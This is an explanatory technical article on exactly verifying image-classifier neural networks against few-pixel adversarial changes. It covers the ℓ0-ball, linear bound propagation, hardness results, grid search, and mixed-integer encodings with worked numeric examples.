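# Exact and deterministic verification of neural networks against few-pixel perturbations

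## What it means to verify a classifier against few-pixel changes

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In a few-pixel attack, someone makes the classifier return a wrong label by changing only a few pixels. Robustness verification tries to prove, for one particular network and image, that no such change alters the label.

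Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, showed that changing a single pixel can be enough to make a network misclassify an image. Each candidate in their search consisted of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values. The search began with 400 random candidates, produced 400 new ones from them in every round, kept the better of each pair, and ran for at most 100 rounds. It used only the network's class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of the images for three different networks. On the larger ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 16.04% of the images against the AlexNet network.

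The search is a heuristic, so an image on which it found nothing may still contain a pixel that, if changed, would change the label. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) write that attacks overestimate how robust a network is, while verification underestimates it. Researchers still study one-pixel attacks, and *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites, among others, attacks on digital pathology images and on systems that recognise facial expressions.

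### Scores, margins and the ℓ0-ball

A classifier is a function f that maps an image to a list of scores, one per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. A 28 × 28 greyscale image is represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A 32 × 32 colour image is represented as 3,072 numbers, because each of its 1,024 pixels has red, green and blue channels.

Suppose the network predicts class c on the original image x. The margin of c over another class j is the difference between their scores, f_c(x) − f_j(x). If a handwritten 3 scores 4.1 for "3" and 3.2 for "8", the margin over "8" is 0.9. With ten classes, the prediction remains c as long as all nine margins are positive.

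The pixel budget t is the largest number of pixels that the attacker may change. The ℓ0-ball of radius t around x is the set of all images within that budget:

B_t(x) = { y ∈ D : the number of pixels i with y_i ≠ x_i is at most t }

Here D is the set of all possible images, and y_i is pixel i with all its channels. The budget limits only the number of changed pixels, so a pixel may go from black to white. Most work on verification instead concerns the ℓ∞-ball, in which every pixel may change by at most a small amount ε. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) notes that many verifiers exist for ℓ∞-balls but very few for ℓ0-balls.

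The shape of the ℓ0-ball explains part of this imbalance. Su and colleagues picture a three-pixel image as a point in three-dimensional space. Changing one pixel moves the point along one of three lines that cross there, and changing two pixels moves it within one of three planes. These unions of lines or planes are not convex, because the straight line between two of their points can leave the set. For example, when t = 1, the ball contains an image that differs from x only in pixel 5 and another that differs only in pixel 9. The image halfway between them differs from x in both pixels, so it lies outside the ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that the verifiers that scale typically rely on a technique built for convex sets.

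For colour images, the guarantee also depends on whether one counts pixels or channel values. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and an attacker repaints it pure red, (1, 0, 0). This changes one pixel but three channel values. A proof that allows for one changed channel value would cover a move of the red channel from 0.2 to 1, but would not cover the repainting. For the same t, counting pixels gives the stronger guarantee, because a proof for t pixels also covers every change of t channel values, which lie in at most t pixels. The ℓ0-ball defined above counts a colour pixel once, however many of its channels change. Some attack programs, such as σ-zero, count channel values instead. For this reason, Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, did not use σ-zero for their CIFAR-10 network, although they otherwise used it to screen out images with known counterexamples.

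The property that a verifier has to prove is

min over j ≠ c, min over y ∈ B_t(x), of f_c(y) − f_j(y) > 0

This means that the minimum of every margin over the ℓ0-ball is positive. The property is local and concerns one image and its surroundings. It does not require the prediction to be correct, so a network may robustly misclassify a 3 as an 8. Li and colleagues use the true label instead of c. The two versions agree on every image that the network classifies correctly, which are the images on which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen run their verifier.

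### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every image in a given set. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust case robust. Even a program that returns "unknown" on every input is sound. A sound verifier is complete, or exact, if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, which is an actual image in the set that receives a different label. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" on a robust case, so that result is not evidence that the network is weak there.

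The scoring rules of the field's annual competition reflect how much a false proof matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and a 150-point deduction for an incorrect result.

Complete verification can be slow. The problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reported that Reluplex, a complete method, could take several hours to find the smallest successful attack on a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. The paper's own incomplete method, CROWN, computed a guaranteed bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons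 in about a minute on one processor core. In practice, complete verifiers also run under time limits, so they can stop without an answer.

Even a sound proof rests on assumptions. A verifier that passes its hardest cases to an outside solver is sound only if that solver is sound, and Deng and colleagues state their soundness theorem on that condition. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, whereas networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details of how the network runs.

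### Probabilistic certificates and patch attacks

Two other kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse with a deterministic proof against any t changed pixels.

A deterministic verifier never certifies a non-robust image. A probabilistic verifier refuses to certify one only with high probability, for which Li and colleagues give the example of 99.9%. The chance comes from the algorithm's random draws, not from the image. At that level, a run over 1,000 non-robust images may produce one false certificate on average. Certificates also differ in which classifier they describe. Some methods replace the network's single prediction with a vote over many partly blanked copies of the image, and their certificates then hold for the vote and not for the network on its own.

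The other is protection against patch attacks, in which the changed pixels must lie together in one contiguous region, like a sticker on a road sign. This restriction removes most of the attacker's choices. A 2 × 2 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in 729 positions, while the same image has more than 15 billion sets of four pixels. A proof against changes to any t pixels also covers every patch of up to t pixels, but a proof against patches does not cover scattered changes. In practice the stronger proof seldom replaces the weaker one because, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe, few-pixel attacks typically allow fewer changed pixels than patch attacks do. For example, a proof for t = 5 does not cover a 5 × 5 patch, which has 25 pixels.

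### The box neighbourhood

For a set S of pixels, the box neighbourhood of an image x contains every image in which the pixels in S take any value and the rest keep their values from x. A list of intervals describes it, with [0, 1] for each pixel in S and the single value x_i for each pixel i outside S. A colour pixel has one interval per channel.

Standard verifiers accept such a list of intervals directly, because their usual input is a box. An ℓ∞-ball, for example, is a box whose intervals run from x_i − ε to x_i + ε within the permitted range. The verifier needs no changes when some intervals are very wide and the others contain only a single value. The specification format of the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe also allows several boxes at once.

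If S has exactly t pixels, its box neighbourhood contains every change the attacker can make inside S. The ℓ0-ball is the union of these boxes over all t-pixel sets. Checking every box would settle the question exactly, but Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 × 10¹² such sets for a 28 × 28 image and t = 5.

A single box around the whole ball loses the limit t on the number of changed pixels. The box has to include every value that each pixel takes anywhere in the ball. Even at t = 1, the attacker may pick any pixel and give it any value, so the interval for every pixel is [0, 1] and the box is the entire image space. The box is therefore the same for t = 1 as for t = 784. For a black image of three pixels, (0, 0, 0), and t = 2, the box contains the white image (1, 1, 1), although reaching it takes three changes.

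This box contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. A more precise verifier would not help. Even a complete one would find a real counterexample in the box, quite possibly an ordinary picture of another class, which would not show whether an attacker who can change only t pixels could change the label. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen conclude that a box verifier cannot directly prove robustness over an ℓ0-ball in which any pixel can change.

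### Linear bounds on one neuron

A box contains infinitely many images, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Most incomplete verifiers use linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron's value between two linear functions of the input and then optimises these functions over the input set. A network alternates weighted sums with non-linear functions such as the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weighted sums are already linear, so the verifier only needs to approximate the non-linear functions.

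Take one ReLU, and suppose the verifier has already established that its input z lies between l = −1 and u = 1. For the upper line, Zhang and colleagues use the chord that joins the two ends of the curve, u(z − l)/(u − l), which in this case is (z + 1)/2. For the lower line, any αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. Hence

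αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 for every z in [−1, 1]

| z | ReLU | Upper line | Lower line, α = 0 | Lower line, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The upper line is exact at both ends and too high by 0.5 at z = 0. With α = 0, the lower line is exact for negative z and too low by 1 at z = 1. With α = 1, it is exact for positive z and too low by 1 at z = −1. These errors depend on the interval. At z = 0, the upper line is too high by −ul/(u − l), so an interval of [−0.5, 0.5] would halve the error to 0.25. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line and the error disappears. Large input sets are hard to verify because they widen the interval at each neuron, and the errors of one layer widen the intervals of the next.

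The error can make a proof fail even when the prediction is safe. Suppose a margin equals 0.3 + max(0, z) − z/2, where the last term comes from a connection that bypasses the neuron. Its true minimum over [−1, 1] is 0.3, at z = 0, so the prediction is safe. If the verifier replaces the ReLU with the lower line of slope 0, the margin becomes 0.3 − z/2, with a minimum of −0.2. Slope 1 gives 0.3 + z/2, whose minimum is also −0.2. Both lower bounds are valid, but the verifier returns "unknown" with either one. With slope 1/2, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.3, so the proof succeeds. Where a ReLU enters the margin with a negative weight, the verifier has to use the upper line instead. The program α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, optimises its bounds by gradient ascent and combines them with branch-and-bound, which splits a problem it cannot prove directly into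 smaller cases, such as z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0.

In a full network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. This gives one linear function of the pixel values that lies below the margin for every image in the input set. Over a box, the function reaches its minimum when each value with a positive weight is at the lower end of its interval and each value with a negative weight is at the upper end. If the minimum is positive for every class other than c, the network is robust on the box. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) prove that such bounds are sound for general input sets, not only boxes, and apply them to sentences in which an attacker swaps words for synonyms. Only the final minimisation changes with the set, and it can also be solved exactly for the ℓ0-ball.

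## Why testing every set of pixels is infeasible

An attacker who can change up to t pixels chooses which pixels to change and what values to give them. The verifier therefore has to consider a very large number of t-pixel sets and, for each set, bound the margins over infinitely many values. Deng and colleagues similarly write that a verifier must check all the pixel sets while keeping its bounds on the network tight.

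### The number of pixel sets

An image with v pixels has v!/(t!(v − t)!) sets of exactly t pixels. The box neighbourhoods of these sets together make up the ℓ0-ball, so smaller sets don't need to be checked separately. The table gives the number of sets for a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels) and the total running time if each check takes a millisecond.

| t | Sets of t pixels | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
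| 1 | 784 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 22 hours |
| 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 181 days |
| 5 | about 2.4 × 10¹² | 77 years |
| 6 | about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10,000 years |

Even with a thousand processors in parallel, checking every set would take 28 days for t = 5 and about ten years for t = 6. A 32 × 32 image has even more sets, with about 9.3 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. The verifier can stop at the first counterexample if the image is not robust, but a proof of robustness has to account for every set. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* calls checking each set separately infeasible in practice for t above 2, and uses coverings to check many sets together, which reduces the number of checks.

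The millisecond in this calculation is the time needed to check all values of a set of pixels at once. Running the network on each image separately would take far longer. If a greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, the 306,936 pairs alone give about 2 × 10¹⁰ images. A colour pixel has 256³ possible colours, so a 32 × 32 colour image has about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ variants at t = 1.

### Pixels that are harmless on their own

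It is tempting to test the pixels one at a time and then ignore those that do no damage. This fails because pixels can act together. Take an image of two black pixels, (0, 0), whose values may lie anywhere in [0, 1], and suppose that the margin is

1.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The margin on the original image is 1.5. If the attacker changes only one pixel, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so the ReLU stays at zero and the margin remains 1.5. Testing each pixel separately therefore shows no drop in the margin. But if both pixels become white, the ReLU outputs 1 and the margin falls to −0.5, which changes the class.

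The example extends to any budget t. If the margin is 1.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁ + … + x_t − (t − 1)) and the image is black, changing any t − 1 pixels leaves the margin at 1.5, but turning all of x₁, …, x_t white flips the class. A proof of robustness to t − 1 changed pixels therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to t.

### Values between black and white

Another possible saving is to try only the two extreme values of each pixel. This would be enough for a linear margin, but a network's margin can be lowest somewhere in between. Suppose one pixel is 0 in the original image and the margin is

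1 − 4·(ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5))

The expression in brackets is shaped like a tent. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting the pixel to black or white leaves the class unchanged, but setting it to mid-grey changes it. Testing more values catches this attack, but another network's margin can have a narrower dip below zero between any two tested values. For example, the margin 1 − 16·(ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.375) + ReLU(x − 0.5)) equals 1 at all five values in the table but −1 at x = 0.375.

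### Complexity results

Better algorithms can avoid much of this work on particular networks, but complexity theory limits what they can achieve in the worst case. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a program can check evidence for a "yes" answer in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. In verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and a program can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Asking whether the network is robust swaps the "yes" and "no" answers, so that problem is in coNP.

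The first result concerns the values of the pixels. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The input constraints can, for example, define a box. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, whose output reaches a required value exactly when the formula is true.

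Because the inputs may take any value in [0, 1], the proof must also restrict each one to values near 0 or 1. For a small ε, Katz and colleagues do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition fails because it also allows x = 0.5, where both terms are zero. The tent function from the previous example fixes this, because ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1.

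Earlier hardness proofs needed either many outputs or many layers, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). The paper shows that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region that contains an open set. The box over a chosen set of pixels is such a region once the verifier substitutes the values of all the other pixels. Bounding one margin over one box is therefore already hard when the number of pixels in the box can grow.

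The obvious exact method is slow because it checks every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex had 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and could ignore many ReLUs altogether. Mixed-integer solvers, which the next section covers, have to deal with the same cases.

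Choosing which pixels to change is hard for a separate reason. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study the "minimum change required" problem, which is to decide whether changing at most t features of a given input of 0s and 1s can alter a classifier's decision. They prove that this takes polynomial time for a linear classifier and is NP-complete for a multilayer ReLU network.

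The worst set of changes is easy to find for a linear classifier because the effects of the features add up. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 whenever 3x₁ − 5x₂ − 2x₃ + 5 is at least 0, and the input is (1, 0, 1), which scores 6. Flipping the first feature lowers the score by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third raises it by 2. No single flip changes the decision, since even flipping the second feature leaves a score of 1. Flipping the first two features changes the decision by lowering the score to −2. To check t flips, a program only has to sort the features by their effect and flip the t that lower the score most.

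For multilayer networks, Barceló and colleagues start from vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether at most t points of a graph can be chosen so that every line has a chosen point at one of its ends. They build a network that has one input per point and outputs 1 if every line has an end whose input is 1. The inputs all start at 0, and the network outputs 0. Changing at most t inputs can change this output exactly when t points are enough to cover the graph.

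In this construction, setting every selected input to 1 is always the best attack, so one run of the network is enough to check whether a given set works. The only hard part is finding such a set. The same is true when pixels can take any value in [0, 1], because raising an input of this network never lowers its output.

### What a small budget makes easier

In these results, t can grow with the problem, but a verifier typically uses a small fixed t, such as 3 or 5. For fixed t, the number of pixel sets grows only polynomially with the size of the image, and checking each set also becomes easier in principle. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all the regions on which a ReLU network is linear and solves linear programs on each. For d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer,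 its running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. A box over t greyscale pixels has d = t free inputs, and a box over t colour pixels has d = 3t. If both t and the number of layers are fixed, checking every set therefore takes polynomial time.

The polynomial is too large to be useful in practice. For t = 5 and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, n^(hd) is 10¹⁰ for each of the 2.4 × 10¹² pixel sets. A second hidden layer raises it to 10²⁰. Froese and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers, no algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability. The result applies to the worst case, so some methods could still be fast on many trained networks.

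Choosing the pixels may also remain hard when t is small. The proof by Barceló and colleagues does not by itself rule out a fast method for small t, because vertex cover can be solved in time proportional to 2^t times the size of the graph. They therefore analyse their problem more finely, for networks whose weights have few digits, and find that it gets harder with depth. If the complexity classes they use are all distinct, as they assume, the problem is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

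Fixing t also doesn't remove the difficulty caused by the network's depth, even once the pixels are chosen. Froese and colleagues show that with a single input and an unlimited number of layers, it is still NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. The tent function suggests why. Doubled in height, it maps [0, 1] onto itself in two straight pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten hidden layers with two ReLUs each produce 1,024 pieces from one pixel.

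### An exhaustive search over a grid

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, enumerated the pixel sets anyway. Their program, L0-TRE, looks for the maximum safe radius of an image, which is the largest t for which the prediction is robust. It works upwards from t = 1, and in each round does the following:

1. It lists all sets of t pixels and tries 1/ε values for each pixel, which gives (1/ε)^t images per set. A graphics processor runs the network on these images in parallel.
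2. For each set, it keeps the image on which the network's confidence in the original class drops most, and sorts the sets by this drop.
3. It checks the label of the first image in the list. If the label has changed, the safe radius is t − 1 and the search ends. If not, the lower bound on the safe radius rises to t.
4. It applies the changes in the list one after another, all to the same image, until the label changes, and then undoes those that were unnecessary. The number of pixels still changed is an upper bound on the size of the smallest attack.

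The lower bound rises by one in each round until the program finds an attack, so the two bounds eventually meet, and they were often close early on. In a test on 5,300 images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, the midpoint between the bounds averaged 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 at the end. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

The upper bound holds without assumptions because it comes with an actual image that the network labels differently. Used as an attack on CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed an average of 2.62 pixels after only its first round, the fewest of the programs in the comparison.

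The lower bound is less secure. Ruan and colleagues state as a theorem that no change within it can alter the label. They assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a constant K times the change in the input. For one pixel, the true minimum can then be up to K·ε/2 below the lowest value on the grid. A verifier would need K to subtract this error from the grid minimum before declaring an image safe. L0-TRE only checks the label at a grid point, and the proof of the theorem treats the grid minimum as exact. In the narrow tent example described earlier, the margin is 1 at every multiple of 0.25, but the slope is 16, so the true minimum could be lower by 16 × 0.125 = 2. The corrected bound is −1, and a sound verifier would not certify the image.

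Another gap arises when the network has more than two classes, even if the attacker may use only the values on the grid. Suppose the confidence in the original class starts at 0.9. One change leaves the three classes at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another leaves them at 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first causes the larger drop, but only the second changes the label. L0-TRE would check only the first and raise its lower bound. Sorting by the smallest margin instead of the largest drop would fix this without extra runs of the network. Without both corrections, the lower bound is an unproven estimate.

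Ruan and colleagues also claim to prove that finding the safe radius is NP-hard. They count the steps of the grid search, up to (1 + 1/ε)^v for v pixels, which shows only that this algorithm is slow. The reduction from vertex cover does prove hardness.

With ε = 0.25, or four values per pixel, the search reached t = 3 on the 14 × 14 digits, which takes about 79 million runs of the network per image. On digits of the usual 28 × 28 size, it reached t = 2, which takes 4.9 million runs per image; t = 3 would take 5.1 billion. On five large ImageNet networks, Ruan and colleagues ran only t = 1, for a single image.

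## Exact encodings as mixed-integer programs

A grid search can miss a counterexample that lies between two tested values. A mixed-integer program (MIP) avoids this by describing the network and all permitted pixel values with linear constraints. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 represent whether a given ReLU passes its input on and whether the attacker changes a given pixel. A general-purpose solver searches for the permitted image with the smallest margin.

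*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced a ReLU encoding that few-pixel verifiers still use. The encoding handles any network made of piecewise-linear layers, such as convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, and any input set that is a union of polyhedra. The ℓ0-ball is such a set because it is a union of boxes. The paper's experiments covered other perturbations, mostly ℓ∞-balls.

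### Constraints for neurons and pixels

Let h be the input of a ReLU and r = max(0, h) its output, and suppose that h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a 0/1 variable a and four inequalities:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ h

r ≤ u·a

r ≤ h − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, then r ≥ 0 and r ≤ u·a force r = 0, and r ≥ h then requires h ≤ 0. If a = 1, then r ≥ h and r ≤ h − l·(1 − a) force r = h, and r ≥ 0 then requires h ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. If the range [l, u] does not include both negative and positive numbers, the ReLU is linear on that range and needs no 0/1 variable.

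The pixels need a similar switch. Let x_i be the original value of pixel i, y_i its new value, and z_i a 0/1 variable:

x_i·(1 − z_i) ≤ y_i ≤ x_i + (1 − x_i)·z_i for every pixel i

z_1 + z_2 + … + z_v ≤ t

When z_i = 0, both bounds in the first constraint equal x_i, so the pixel keeps its value. When z_i = 1, the pixel may take any value from 0 to 1. The second constraint limits the number of changed pixels to t.

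A colour pixel has one such constraint per channel, and all three share the same z_i. With a separate 0/1 variable for each channel, the program would count changed channel values instead of changed pixels.

The solver minimises each margin in turn. If every minimum is positive, the proof is complete. If one is negative, the values y_i at that minimum form a counterexample.

A 28 × 28 greyscale image adds 784 0/1 pixel variables to those for the ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues could limit the total, Euclidean or largest change to an image without extra 0/1 variables. In a thesis on creating adversarial examples with mixed-integer programs, Zhu found that measuring distance by the number of changed inputs left a large portion of the instances unsolved.

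### A program small enough to solve by hand

The previous section described a network with the margin 1.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and an image of two black pixels, (0, 0). Since each pixel lies between 0 and 1, the input of the ReLU lies in [−1, 1]. The program is

minimise 1.5 − 2r

subject to

- 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ z₁ and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ z₂
- z₁ + z₂ ≤ t
- h = y₁ + y₂ − 1
- r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ a and r ≤ h + 1 − a
- z₁, z₂ and a are each 0 or 1

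The solver starts with a relaxed version in which z₁, z₂ and a may take any value between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Every solution of the original program is also allowed in the relaxed one, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum.

For t = 1, the pixel constraints give y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, so h ≤ 0. The output r is then at most a and at most 1 − a, so it cannot exceed 0.5. The relaxed margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is below the true minimum of 1.5 but still positive, so one linear program completes the proof.

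For t = 2, the relaxed minimum is −0.5, with y₁, y₂, z₁, z₂, a and r all equal to 1. The 0/1 variables already have permitted values, so this solution describes a real image. It is the attack from the previous section, in which both pixels turn white.

### How the solver branches and bounds

The relaxed minimum can also be negative when no attack exists. The solver then picks a 0/1 variable with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, setting the variable to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It solves the relaxed version of each, discards those with a positive minimum, and splits the others again if necessary. If no subproblems remain, the prediction is robust. If the solver finds a solution with a negative margin in which every 0/1 variable is 0 or 1, it has found an attack.

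Suppose the verifier had only established the range [−2, 2] for the neuron in the example. This range is correct but twice as wide as necessary, and the last two ReLU constraints become r ≤ 2a and r ≤ h + 2(1 − a). With t = 1, h = 0 and a = 0.5, they allow r = 1, so the relaxed margin falls to −0.5 even though no single pixel can change the class. The solver then has to split on a. If a = 0, then r = 0. If a = 1, then r = h, which must be zero because h cannot be positive. The margin is 1.5 in both cases, but the wider range has increased the number of linear programs from one to three.

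Splitting on a pixel variable can also be necessary. Suppose the image is the same black one and the margin is 1 − 3y₁ + 3·ReLU(y₁ − y₂), which equals 1 − 3·min(y₁, y₂). If only one pixel changes, the other remains 0 and the margin is 1. But for t = 1, the relaxed program allows z₁ = z₂ = 0.5, so both pixels can become mid-grey and the margin falls to −0.5. A narrower neuron range would not help, because the error comes from letting both pixels change partway. Splitting on z₁ removes the error. If z₁ = 0, the first pixel remains black, and if z₁ = 1, the budget is used up and the second pixel remains black, so the margin is at least 1 in both cases. The relaxed pixel constraints describe the convex hull of the ℓ0-ball, whose shape Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out.

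In the worst case, the solver has to check every choice of pixels with every combination of ReLU states. For three pixels of a 28 × 28 image and 100 ReLUs, that is roughly 10³⁸ cases. Good bounds let the solver discard most of them in large groups. However, until the solver has chosen the pixels, the range of each neuron has to allow for every choice, which leaves more ReLUs undecided.

### The effect of neuron ranges

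Tjeng and colleagues therefore spend time narrowing the ranges before the main search. They compute a rough range for each neuron with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions. If the range for a ReLU's input includes both negative and positive values, they solve linear programs to narrow it.

They measured how much their improvements matter on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞-ball of radius 0.1 around each image. In one test, they computed the ranges as if the input could be any image. In another, they replaced each range [l, u] with a symmetric range [−M, M], where M is the larger of −l and u.

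| Version | Mean time per image | Mean subproblems explored | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 seconds | 1.9 | 0% |
| Ranges computed over all images | 58 seconds | 650 | 0.5% |
| Symmetric ranges | 4,598 seconds | 1,279 | 3% |

The 58 seconds exclude about an hour spent first computing ranges that could be reused for every image. This version is the most relevant to few-pixel attacks because the smallest box around an ℓ0-ball is the entire image space. A whole-ball encoding starts with equally loose ranges if it computes them from that box.

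A verifier can compute tighter bounds by taking the pixel budget into account. In the two-pixel example with t = 1, the true range of the ReLU's input is [−1, 0], so the ReLU always outputs zero. The variable a then disappears, and the first linear program gives the exact minimum of 1.5.

The number of undecided ReLUs also predicts running time better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, but trained differently. One averaged 121 undecided ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. These results depended on each pixel changing only slightly, so they provide little evidence about how the solver would handle attacks that can turn a black pixel white.

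### Encoding the whole ball or only the leftover cases

A verifier can give the solver the whole ℓ0-ball at once, with a variable z_i for every pixel. Alternatively, it can divide the ball into smaller parts, check these with faster incomplete methods, and use the solver only for sets of exactly t pixels that remain unproven. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, takes the second approach.

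The encoding of a leftover case is much smaller than a whole-ball encoding. The t pixels are already chosen, so no variables are needed to select them, and every other pixel is a constant. The difference is especially large for convolutional networks, because each first-layer neuron depends on only a small area of the image. The 4,804-ReLU networks just described have 3,136 neurons in their first layer, arranged as 16 filters of 4 × 4 pixels that move two pixels at a time. A pixel lies within at most four positions of each filter, so it affects at most 64 of these neurons. Three chosen pixels affect at most 192, so at least 2,944 keep the values they have on the original image, whereas any of the 3,136 could change in a whole-ball encoding.

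Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with a whole-ball program that combined the pixel constraints with Tjeng and colleagues' ReLU encoding. They ran this program with the commercial solver Gurobi for t = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Method | Fully connected cases verified | Convolutional cases verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-ball program | 1,245 | 0 | 58.7 seconds |
| FocusBranch | 1,599 | 1,200 | 67.7 seconds (44.6 on fully connected networks) |

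Each case is one image on one network with one value of t. The benchmark contained 1,817 fully connected cases without a known counterexample. The whole-ball program verified about 69% of them and FocusBranch 88%, so whole-ball encoding is competitive on small networks, even for several pixels. Its failure on every convolutional case may be due as much to size as to architecture, because the fully connected networks had 384 to 1,536 neurons and the convolutional ones had 3,604 to 34,688. FocusBranch also ran on four graphics processors, so the running times reflect hardware as well as the algorithms.

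FocusBranch called the solver Gurobi at least once in 206 of the 2,799 cases it verified, or 7.4%. The share was 10.1% for t = 4 and 2.7% for t = 6. Hard leftover cases may still be common, because an image with many of them is more likely to run out of time and drop out of the count. Deng and colleagues also tried the specialised verifier α,β-CROWN in place of Gurobi on their smallest network at t = 3, but it was ten times slower on average.

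### Fixing variables through dependencies

Some 0/1 variables depend on each other, and a verifier can pass these dependencies to the solver in advance. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) uses such dependencies for a different problem, which covers all possible images instead of one. Its program, VHAGaR, computes how large the margin of a class must be so that no change of a given kind can alter the prediction.

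Because the original image is unknown, VHAGaR encodes the network twice, once for the original image and once for the changed image. A network with n ReLUs then has 2n variables for their states, which raises the number of possible combinations from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. Many of these combinations can never occur, because the two copies receive nearly the same input.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the example of a 4 × 4 image in which the attacker blackens the pixel in one corner. The network has four ReLUs in its first hidden layer and two in its second. They derive the following relations:

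1. Three ReLUs in the first layer do not depend on the corner pixel. Each has the same state in both copies, so one variable can serve for both.
2. The remaining ReLU in the first layer gives the pixel a positive weight. Blackening the pixel can only lower its input, so if it is off for the clean image, it must also be off for the changed one.
3. In the second layer, the output of the affected ReLU can only raise or only lower each neuron's input, depending on the sign of its weight. This rules out one of the four combinations of states for each of the two neurons.

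Without these relations, the six pairs of ReLUs have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of states. With them, the three pairs whose states must be equal have two combinations each and the other three pairs have three each, which leaves 2³ × 3³ = 216.

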